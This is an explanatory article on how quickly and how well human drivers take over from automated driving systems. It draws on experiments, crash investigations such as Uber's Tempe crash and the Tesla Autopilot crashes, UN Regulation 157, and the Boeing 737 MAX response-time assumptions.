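Kubota (2016) describes the experiment in an account for Stanford University. Twenty-two people drove a real car around a test course. In each 15-second run, they steered along a straight and changed lanes, then took their hands off the wheel while the car drove itself back to the start. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so turning the steering wheel by 15 degrees turned the front wheels by 7.5 degrees instead of 1. After ten runs with this very sensitive steering,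 the drivers did six more with the original ratio.

The drivers steered noticeably worse even though they knew about the steering change in advance and could try it out on the straight. In Popular Science's *New study*, co-author Lene Harbott says they tended to overshoot their first large movement and then had to correct it. When the original steering came back, they turned the wheel too little.

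The researchers explain this by a difference between two kinds of learning. People can know that the steering has changed and plan for it, but their control of the movement adjusts only through practice. A dashboard message saying that the steering will feel different would therefore be of limited help. Russell and colleagues found that drivers had to adapt to the new steering ratio but not to a change in the force they felt at the wheel.

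The experiment greatly exaggerates the change in steering response that most drivers would face. Going from 60 to 120 km/h at most doubles the effect of a steering movement, but the researchers multiplied it by 7.5. Even then, nobody missed the lane change. However, these drivers could test the wheel on a straight road and had no obstacle to avoid. In an emergency, the first large steering movement may matter most.

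### Drivers who watched the hazard and crashed

People can also fail to act while looking straight at the danger. The Volvo track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), tested 106 drivers in three experiments. The drivers supervised a highly reliable Level 2 system while following another car. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The drivers' own car neither warned them nor avoided the object.

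The system's reminders to supervise it kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Afterwards, the drivers who had crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object. They had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. They did not know that avoiding the object was up to them, even though they had no book to put down and no pedals to search for. A system that checks for eyes on the road and hands on the wheel can't detect this misunderstanding.

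Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza repeated the scene in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (2022), using a simulated Level 3 system that issued a takeover request. A hidden driver in the back seat steered, so the person in front believed the car was driving itself. The researchers used data from 48 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. The participants followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, and the obstacle was an inflatable car.

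One group received the request 9 seconds before they would reach the obstacle, and another 18 seconds before. A third group used adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves steering to the driver. The car in front moved aside 3 seconds before the obstacle in all three conditions. Drivers in the automated groups had to switch the automation off by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds.

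| Average result | Adaptive cruise control | Request 9 s before | Request 18 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel after the request | – | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Automation off after the request | – | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road for good after the request | – | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Crashes | 0 of 15 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 16 |

The earlier request did not make people much slower to take over, so they had far longer to drive by hand before the car in front moved aside. If the car kept its speed, the average driver in the 18-second group had been in control for 10 seconds by then, compared with only 1.6 seconds in the 9-second group. Drivers in the 18-second group then steered around the obstacle more gently than those in either of the other groups.

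According to the abstract, drivers with the early request also braked sooner, even before they could see the obstacle. But by the counts in the results, most of the early braking was in the other group, so the difference in sideways acceleration is better evidence in favor of an early request.

None of the 33 drivers who received a request crashed. If each had faced the 28% risk from the Level 2 study, the chance of no crashes would be about 1 in 43,000, so something in the new set-up made a large difference. Pipkorn and colleagues think it was clear who was responsible because drivers received a request, then deliberately switched the automation off, and then heard a voice telling them to drive. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways, including what people had to do during the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared.

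Zero crashes among 33 people is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true crash rate of almost 9%. One driver in the 18-second group was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat when the request came. The earlier request gave her the extra time she needed to move her legs and free her hands.

### Why track results look better than simulator results

In the original blocked-lane experiment, drivers who had been using automation produced accelerations two to three times as high as those of people driving by hand. On the Volvo track, even drivers given the later request had peak accelerations only about 1.2 times as high as those of drivers using adaptive cruise control. These two results alone do not show that simulators exaggerate the danger.

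The timing of the requests is another possible explanation. Most simulator experiments issue the request when the obstacle appears, so the driver has to get ready while the gap is closing, whereas someone driving by hand can respond at once. On the track, the request came at least 6 seconds before the driver could see what the car in front was blocking from view. Most people had finished preparing by then, so they were nearly as ready for the emergency as the comparison group.

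The track scene was also slower, at up to 70 km/h instead of 120, and less surprising. Drivers could see the inflatable car for a few seconds on the approach before the lead car hid it again. All 15 drivers using adaptive cruise control said they had noticed it before the lead car moved aside.

*Automation Aftereffects* describes a similar test with traffic cones instead of an inflatable car. Seventeen people steered through a simulated roadworks zone at 60 to 70 km/h, once after driving by hand, once after 4.5 minutes of automation and once after 14 minutes. The takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone and, as in the inflatable-car test, several seconds before the car in front revealed the zone.

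Nobody crashed, and people began to steer slightly earlier after automation than after manual driving. After 14 minutes of automation, they started 3.19 seconds before the first cone, compared with 3.01 seconds in the manual run. They also drove through about 1 metre per second faster, and their peak sideways acceleration averaged 1.57 m/s² instead of 1.28. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the car slowed while people were looking for the accelerator, and that they then sped up to catch the car in front.

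Drivers took an average of 3.5 seconds to switch the automation off after the longer drive and 2.9 seconds after the shorter one. Most of the difference comes from four people who let go of the buttons too soon on their first attempt. Without them, the average after the longer drive is 3.1 seconds. The buttons seem a more likely cause of the delay than tiredness, and better controls might remove it.

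These drivers had already been through the cones twice, once for practice and once for the manual comparison, so the test provides little evidence about a first encounter. Pipkorn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the track or the timing made the results better than in simulators. Separating the two would require running the same scene on a track and in a simulator, with the same gap between request and obstacle. Until then, the track studies are good evidence for warning drivers before the danger appears, but not that real drivers cope well when the warning and the danger arrive together.

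### How researchers score a takeover

Researchers use several measures of takeover quality. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Researchers take its lowest value during the manoeuvre, and a higher minimum means a larger safety margin. Peak acceleration shows how violent the manoeuvre was and how much of the tyres' grip it used. Some researchers combine braking and sideways acceleration into one figure, √(*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ²). The standard deviation of lane position shows how steadily the car kept its course.

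These measures can rank the same drivers in opposite orders. Suppose three drivers in the blocked-lane scene all start braking 3 seconds after the request, at 120 km/h and 133 metres from the obstacle. If a driver decelerates at a constant rate *a* and stops *m* metres short of the obstacle, the minimum time to collision is √(2*m*/*a*), as long as that minimum occurs after braking has begun.

| Braking | Distance left after stopping | Minimum time to collision |
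|---|---|---|
| 4.3 m/s² | 4 m | 1.4 s |
| 5.7 m/s² | 36 m | 3.5 s |
| 8.0 m/s² | 64 m | 4.0 s |

The driver who brakes hardest scores best on time to collision and worst on acceleration. Which driver did best depends on what was behind them. If the road behind is empty, the driver who brakes hardest has the most room to spare, but a lorry following closely might not be able to stop as fast.

Changing lanes complicates the comparison further. A fourth driver who moves smoothly into the middle lane, with a sideways acceleration of only 2 m/s², needs about 2.6 seconds. If the car's speed stays the same, the time to collision falls to 1.4 seconds by the end of the lane change. That is the same as for the driver who stopped 4 metres short, even though that driver had a close call and the fourth may have driven perfectly. The standard deviation of lane position is useful only once the manoeuvre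 is over, because changing lanes moves the car 3.5 metres sideways and would make the fourth driver look worst of all.

Steering corrections are just as ambiguous. In Leeds, drivers made more quick corrections after the regular six-minute switch-offs than after switch-offs triggered by looking away, and Merat and colleagues took this as a sign of better control. At Stanford, extra corrections were a sign that drivers had overshot. Both readings are reasonable in context, but the number of corrections alone doesn't show whether a driver is attentive or struggling.

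An experiment from the Polytechnic University of Turin shows how the choice of measure affects design. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of switching automation off: using a pedal, turning the steering wheel or pressing a button. Thirty drivers aged 23 to 38 used each method in a simulator to merge onto a motorway and to leave it. On their last drive, two crashed cars also appeared in their lane on a bend, about 150 metres ahead. The drivers were travelling at 110 km/h and had a time budget of 5 seconds.

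Drivers generally took over fastest and most safely with the pedals, especially when approaching the crashed cars. The button led to the longest takeover times and the lowest minimum times to collision. In ordinary merging and exiting, however, steering was slowest and produced the highest peak accelerations. Whether the steering wheel or the button is more worrying therefore depends on whether a designer looks at acceleration or time to collision.

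The button probably did badly because pressing it only switches the automation off, whereas braking also slows the car. But only about ten drivers used each method in the emergency, and braking also has drawbacks. Karimi and colleagues cite an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues in which people who took over by braking needed longer to change lanes and turned the wheel further than those who took over by steering.

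How long researchers measure after a takeover also matters. Karimi and colleagues recorded the first 5 seconds. The drivers in Leeds steered most erratically 10 to 15 seconds after the automation switched off. If drivers generally behave this way, a 5-second recording would miss their most erratic steering.

How soon a driver must act after a takeover request depends on what counts as driving well. Suppose that a good stop in the blocked-lane scene means braking at no more than 4 m/s² and never coming within 2 seconds of a collision. The driver then needs 147 metres and has to start braking no later than 2.6 seconds after the request. A driver who first brakes after 3.1 seconds, the average in the seven-second group, can still stop before the obstacle but is half a second too late to meet this standard.

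## Records from automated cars in use

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report their disengagements each year. The state defines a disengagement as a switch to manual driving because the technology has failed or because the test driver has to take over for safety (quoted in *Developing IncidentUI*, 2023). From 2015 to 2017 the reports also included reaction times, officially defined as the time from when the car alerted the test driver to a failure until the driver "assumed manual control of the vehicle" (*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, 2021). In early analyses, the average was 0.83 to 0.87 seconds.

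Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data, compared with 2.72 seconds in the pooled experiments. The 1.14-second average mostly reflects the fastest companies. Weighting the four manufacturers equally would give at least 1.40 seconds, so the overall average must give more weight to companies with more takeovers, and the slowest company can have supplied at most about one takeover in seven.

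Part of the gap between test drivers and simulator volunteers may come from how companies keep their records. The official definition doesn't specify what counts as assuming control, so companies may stop timing at different points. Also, when test drivers take over on their own initiative, there is no alert to time from.

Test drivers are also much readier to act. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes Uber's rules for its test cars in Arizona. Operators had to watch the road with their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. They trained for at least three weeks, partly on a closed course where obstacles and dummy pedestrians appeared. An operator following these rules can brake without first putting down a phone or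 finding the pedal. An average of 0.83 seconds fits this well, since it lies between Koppa's averages for drivers who expect to brake (0.54 seconds) and drivers who are surprised (1.31 seconds).

Researchers expected these times to lengthen as test drivers came to trust the cars, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*. One evening in March 2018, an Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, alerted its operator that the automation was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. The car killed a pedestrian about 19 minutes after that.

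### The Tempe crash, second by second

The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, walked across the road in front of it, pushing a bicycle. It was night, but the street was lit. The operator looked down towards her phone 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

The events and the first two distances in this timeline come from the NTSB. The other distances are calculated from the speeds the car recorded. The braking column uses the formula *v*²/2*d*. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9.0 m/s² on that road.

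| Before impact | What happened | Distance left | Braking needed to stop short | Options left for a driver ready to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected something, which the software took for a vehicle outside the car's path | 107 m | 1.8 m/s² | Slow down gently, stop or steer around her |
| 3.9 s | The car left a curve and the pedestrian entered the next lane | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² | The same |
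| 1.5 s | The software placed the object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² | Emergency stop, at the last moment; swerve |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised an emergency and held back its braking for one second | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² | Swerve or slow down; a full stop only if the brakes acted instantly |
| 1.0 s | The operator looked up | 18 m | 9.9 m/s² | Swerve or slow down, but only without any reaction delay |
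| 0.2 s | The car sounded an alert | 3.5 m | 47 m/s² | None that would avoid her |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Even a very fast response would have achieved little. If she had reacted 0.42 seconds after looking up, the average for the most urgent near-crashes in Markkula and colleagues' recordings, she would have had about 0.6 seconds left. Moving the car 2 metres sideways in that time would have required a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than the tyres could provide. Full braking would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph, because brakes take about 0.3 seconds to engage.

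According to the NTSB, an attentive operator had to start full braking no later than 1.9 seconds after the car left the curve, or 2.0 seconds before the impact. This deadline seems too early, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time available at unchanged speed. A braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Calculated from the stopping distance, with 0.3 seconds allowed for the brakes to take effect, the deadline is about 1.5 seconds before the impact.

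Volvo's simulations for the investigation also suggest a later deadline. Uber's software disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system whenever the software was driving. In the simulations, this system started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the scene, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

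An attentive driver would therefore have had between 1.9 and 2.4 seconds after the curve to press the pedal. In Koppa's distribution of reaction times for surprised drivers, about 85% brake within 1.9 seconds and almost 95% within 2.4 seconds. Not all of them would have braked as hard as the road allowed, but the NTSB soundly concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

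The distracted operator might also have stopped in time if the car had alerted her when its radar first detected something. If she had again taken 3 seconds to respond, she would have been about 50 metres from the pedestrian and could have stopped with moderate braking of 4 m/s². But the software did not recognise the danger at that point, and an operator would soon learn to ignore alerts that sounded for every object near the road. Uber had introduced the one-second delay before braking because it worried about false alarms. The car gave no alert during that second, even though the design relied on the operator to act.

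The test driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had driven the route 73 times under automation. That evening, she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Reaction times in disengagement reports include only test drivers who responded, so they are a poor measure of how often drivers aren't watching.

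### Tesla drivers with seconds to spare

*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. A very quick driver could touch the brake in that time, but could not stop from motorway speed. An investigator who checked only whether the automation was on at impact might classify such a crash as manual driving, because Autopilot had already given up control.

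In the eleven crashes with data on drivers' behaviour, every driver had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine received no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before impact. As on the Volvo test track, having their hands on the wheel did not ensure that drivers would act.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers a wider range of Autopilot crashes. For 109 frontal collisions, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The last column below assumes a speed of 120 km/h, a stationary hazard and braking at 5.7 m/s², the average peak deceleration in the seven-second group of the blocked-lane experiment.

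| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | What an attentive driver could have done at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 (17%) | Stop, with at least 7 s to react |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 (37%) | Stop, with at least 2 s to react |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 (39%) | Stop only if the hazard appeared early enough and the reaction was quick |
| Less than 2 s | 8 (7%) | Slow down, but not stop |

A hazard can be visible before a driver recognises it as one. In Markkula and colleagues' recordings, most of the attentive drivers braked within a second of the 0.2 threshold for image growth. A stationary lorry reaches that threshold 5 seconds before impact, so a driver travelling at 120 km/h who brakes a second later would have about 133 metres left and would need 98 to stop. NHTSA's view that attentive drivers could have avoided many of these crashes therefore holds even if they recognised the danger late.

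Among 135 crashes with usable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. These percentages cover only drivers who crashed. Drivers who braked three seconds earlier would mostly have avoided a collision, so they would not be in the sample.

In another 55 crashes, drivers turned the wheel enough to switch off Autopilot's steering, apparently without realizing they had taken over, while its cruise control kept managing the speed. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed less than 5 seconds later. Measuring takeover time by steering angle could count these as immediate, successful takeovers, even though nobody was steering.

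Autopilot's design may have made such confusion more likely. The wheel resisted when drivers tried to steer, and steering harder switched the automatic steering off. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver make a correction and then resumed steering by themselves. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all models with Autopilot after concluding that the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers attentive.

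### A fast takeover that came too late

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui, China, killing three university students. It had been driving at 116 km/h with Xiaomi's driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic to the opposite side, as Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*.

Xiaomi published times from the car's log, which Gizmochina (2025) and ChinaEVHome reproduce:

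| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver assistance is switched on |
| 22:44:24 | The car detects an obstacle, issues a warning and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees to the left and presses the brake to 31% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h |

Both inputs far exceed the usual thresholds of 2 degrees and 10%. They came about a second after the warning, or at most two if both times are rounded down to whole seconds. In the blocked-lane experiment, drivers with a 5-second budget took 2.10 seconds on average, so this driver did well judged by takeover time alone.

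The published times omit fractions of a second, so they don't establish whether the driver could still have stopped. If the crash came 2 seconds after the warning, the barrier was about 60 metres away when the warning sounded. Stopping after a one-second reaction would have required braking at 18 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. If the crash came after 4 seconds, the barrier was about 120 metres away, and the driver could have stopped after the same reaction time by braking at 6 m/s², harder than the driver did.

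Earlier in the drive, the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel, according to Fortune (2025). The times are measured from when the car detected the obstacle, and an attentive driver might have noticed the roadworks sooner. This version of the SU7 relied on cameras and lacked the laser sensors of the more expensive models, but that doesn't establish why the warning came so late. The figures are the manufacturer's own, published while the official investigation was still open.

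### How ordinary owners take over

Most takeovers on real roads are much less dramatic. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* collected 16,446 of them from 364 drivers of 99 car models, mostly in North America. All the cars had Level 2 systems. Each recording covers the 10 seconds before and after the system disengaged.

In about 60% of the recordings, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. These drivers chose what to do and when, so there is no delay to measure. The researchers reviewed the rest and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the car was only keeping to its lane or following another vehicle.

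In 65.6% of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second. In many cars, pressing the brake turns the system off. The moment of disengagement therefore often marks the driver's response and doesn't show when the driver first noticed a problem.

The danger often kept growing after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

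This sounds worse than it is. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces that speed, the time to collision is *s*/*c*, and it changes at the rate

−1 + *sb*/*c*²

Time to collision, the usual safety measure, starts to rise only when the braking *b* is greater than *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. Avoiding a collision takes only half as much braking, *c*²/(2*s*). If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, braking at more than 1.25 m/s² will prevent a collision, but the time to collision falls at first unless the braking exceeds 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will therefore avoid a collision, even though the time to collision initially keeps falling.

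Some takeovers were still close calls. The researchers separately reviewed 749 cases with unusually small margins, violent movements or strong driver responses. In 43% of these, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. After the takeover, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40% of the rapid approaches, and 17% of the drivers braked harder than 5 m/s². In about 30% of the rapid approaches, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or was recorded in the wrong place.

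To examine what prompts people to intervene, the researchers also built a model of how drivers brake after taking over and used it to predict how a person would have approached the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to take over when the automation was closing the gap faster than the model predicted. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second rose by about 20% for every 0.01 per second by which the growth rate of the other vehicle's image exceeded the prediction. Watchful drivers seem to compare the car's behaviour with their own and step in without waiting for an alert. But adding this measure improved predictions of takeovers only slightly.

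The recordings came from equipment running open-source driver-assistance software, and many of the drivers had volunteered their data. People who install it probably know more about automation than the average owner. About two-thirds of the recordings involved the car manufacturer's own system, so the results are not limited to the open-source software.

### Successes without a record

Crash files leave out almost everyone who took over in time, so crash counts alone don't show how risk varies with warning time. In NHTSA's table, drivers could have seen the hazard for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes and for less than 2 seconds in only 8. Suppose, for illustration, that the same group of drivers had met 100,000 hazards visible for at least 5 seconds and 1,000 visible for less than 2. They would have crashed in 0.06% of the first group and 0.8% of the second, so the crash rate would be almost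 14 times as high with short notice.

Nobody knows how many hazards there are, and even the count of crashes is incomplete. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives data from crashes in which the airbags or similar devices have fired. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. The car also needs a working antenna and a mobile signal to send the data, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had missed. Most other manufacturers that NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so a company that collects more data can appear to have more crashes. NHTSA therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates.

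The recordings of ordinary owners, by contrast, start from a takeover, so they leave out cases where the driver should have intervened and did not. They also can't establish whether a takeover prevented a crash or was unnecessary, because there is no record of what would have happened if the driver had left the automation on.

Continuous recording would solve part of this problem because it also captures uneventful driving. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has recorded 122 people this way over 511,000 miles, but even that much driving would contain few serious emergencies. To measure how often drivers fail to respond, researchers need continuous recording from far more cars.

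### Few Level 3 owners to study

All the owners described so far were using Level 2 systems. Level 3 drivers are much harder to study because few Level 3 cars have reached customers. Mercedes began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022 but, like BMW, has since stepped back from Level 3 and now focuses on more capable Level 2 systems.

Like Volkswagen, General Motors still plans Level 3 cars. It announced in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ.

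## Safety rules on how much human action may be relied on

Before regulators approve a car, an airliner or a nuclear reactor, they must decide which human actions the design may rely on. For Level 3 cars, they can't wait for records from owners to decide this. Nuclear engineers say an action has credit if a designer may rely on it instead of an automatic safeguard. A person may still perform an action that has no credit, but the design must be safe without it.

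The rules for automated cars require the machine to manage alone for 10 seconds, and those for reactors require it to do so for 30 minutes. The rules for airliners use a limit of 4 seconds, within which a person has to act.

### Ten seconds before an automated car stops itself

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which may drive only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it does not have to stop in a fast lane. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties.

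When the car detects something unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must immediately issue a takeover request. It then keeps driving. Within 4 seconds, the request must become more insistent and include a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

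For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, which is a time budget of 14.5 seconds at that speed.

Most awake drivers can make a first input within ten seconds, since the average in the pooled experiments was 2.72 seconds. But the German insurers' researchers called for 12 to 15 seconds after a long drive, and people woken 15 seconds before a takeover still drove badly. The regulation can allow for slow drivers because the car stops if they don't respond.

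The regulation doesn't rely on the driver to avoid a sudden collision either. The automation must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane at any speed it may operate at. In the blocked-lane example, stopping from 120 km/h within 233 metres requires braking at only 2.4 m/s², so a car that meets the regulation would have to stop without the driver's help. If avoiding a collision requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, the automation must perform an emergency manoeuvre, either braking as hard as it can or swerving.

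The exception is a severe failure of the car or its automation, after which the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin immediately and the system only has to "aim at" a safe handover. A driver could then have much less than 10 seconds to take over. The regulation counts only very improbable automation failures as severe, such as the loss of an essential control unit, but it also counts a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a severe vehicle failure.

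### Checking whether the driver could respond

The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also monitors signs of alertness, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't confirmed at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

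If a driver falls asleep just after the last confirmed sign, a car that uses the full allowances would warn after 30 seconds, request a takeover after 45 and begin stopping after 55 at the earliest. At 130 km/h, it would have travelled almost 2 kilometres by then. The automation is driving throughout, so the delay does no harm unless the driver has to take over for another reason in the meantime.

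Other provisions deal with problems seen in the crash records. When a driver responds to a request just by taking hold of the wheel, the automation may switch off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. Once it has switched off, no other system may keep steering or controlling the speed. This rules out what happened in 55 Autopilot crashes, where drivers had switched off the steering but not the cruise control. Built-in screens must stop showing films or games when the request comes, although the driver may still be holding a phone or a book.

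China's industry ministry has also made driver monitoring compulsory, in national standard GB 44721-2026, which it published on 4 August 2026 and which is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* ("Level 3 automated driving systems must monitor the driver's ability to take over") that the standard covers Level 3 cars and the more capable Level 4. The automation must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. Manufacturers must submit a safety file, and independent laboratories will test the cars on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

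A system that monitors whether a driver is able to take over has to detect more than whether the driver is awake. The driver on the Volvo test track who had both feet up on the seat would have passed a test based on blinking and head movements. The UN regulation requires an appropriate driving position, but most of the signs it gives as examples would not show where the driver's feet are.

The United Nations has also drawn up a broader regulation for vehicles with automated driving systems of any kind. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to a lane keeping system already approved under the broader regulation.

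### A standard driver for judging the automation

Regulation 157 also uses assumed human reaction times to help determine which collisions the automation has to avoid. In one of two models that the regulation offers as guidance, a "competent and careful" driver starts to assess another vehicle once it has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds more to begin braking and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 m/s². If this driver could have prevented a collision, the automation should prevent it too.

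The two delays before braking add up to 1.15 seconds, close to the median of 1.18 seconds for surprised drivers in Koppa's distribution, so about half of surprised drivers would be slower. At 60 km/h, the standard driver would need about 42 metres to stop, so a stationary car that came into view closer than that would count as unavoidable for a person.

The regulation sets a higher standard for the automation when another vehicle cuts in. If the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automation must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, measured as the vehicle enters the lane, is greater than

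*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here *v* is the closing speed in metres per second, and 6 is the braking in m/s². The first term is the time to collision at which braking would only just prevent a crash, and the 0.35 seconds allows for some delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. Replacing 0.35 with the standard driver's 1.15 seconds would raise it to 1.98 seconds. Nobody in the car has to meet any of these times, so they are not evidence of how quickly a Level 3 driver can take over.

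### Expert drivers who kept watching

Under these rules, a Level 3 driver may stop watching the road. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues doubt that people can use such systems safely without watching. For their 2025 study, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, they took eight professional driving assessors into real Dutch traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a Renault with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden professional driver in front imitated an automated lane keeping system. The assessors thought aloud and pressed two buttons to take over.

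The assessors received 88 takeover requests, 34 of them urgent, and took over another 43 times on their own initiative. Even with the automation on, they kept checking the mirrors and thinking about where they could go if something happened. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that safe use requires active monitoring, which blurs the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3.

The evidence for this is weak because the researchers had told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system and take over whenever necessary. Nobody gave them anything to read or watch, and they had to talk about the driving throughout and look out for motorway exits themselves. People with these instructions, especially driving examiners, would probably keep watching however good the automation was. The study shows what experts think a careful user should do, but it can't show that a driver who looks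 away is unsafe.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite a road experiment by Pipkorn and others that is more directly relevant to the 10 seconds. After a takeover, drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road ahead as much as they did in ordinary manual driving.

### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The sensor was wrong on both flights. The pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel or cut power to the stabilizer's motor.

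The Boeing 737 MAX's safety case depended on pilots responding promptly to an MCAS malfunction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, examined this assumption in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing allowed 1 second for a pilot to recognise the malfunction and 3 seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in 4 seconds it would move it a little over 1 degree, which a pilot should easily be able to correct.

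The 4 seconds came from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for test flights. Test pilots know which fault is coming, so the guidance tells them to wait 3 seconds after recognising it before they respond. JATR found that manufacturers seemed to have used this deliberate wait to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond when they expect nothing to go wrong. The panel found no studies to support the figures. The 3-second figure dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots were expecting.

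In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. CBS News dates this result to 2012, and nobody told the FAA about it. Boeing classed the failure as "major" partly because it assumed pilots would respond within 4 seconds, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. A "major" failure is less severe than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, so the safety requirements are weaker.

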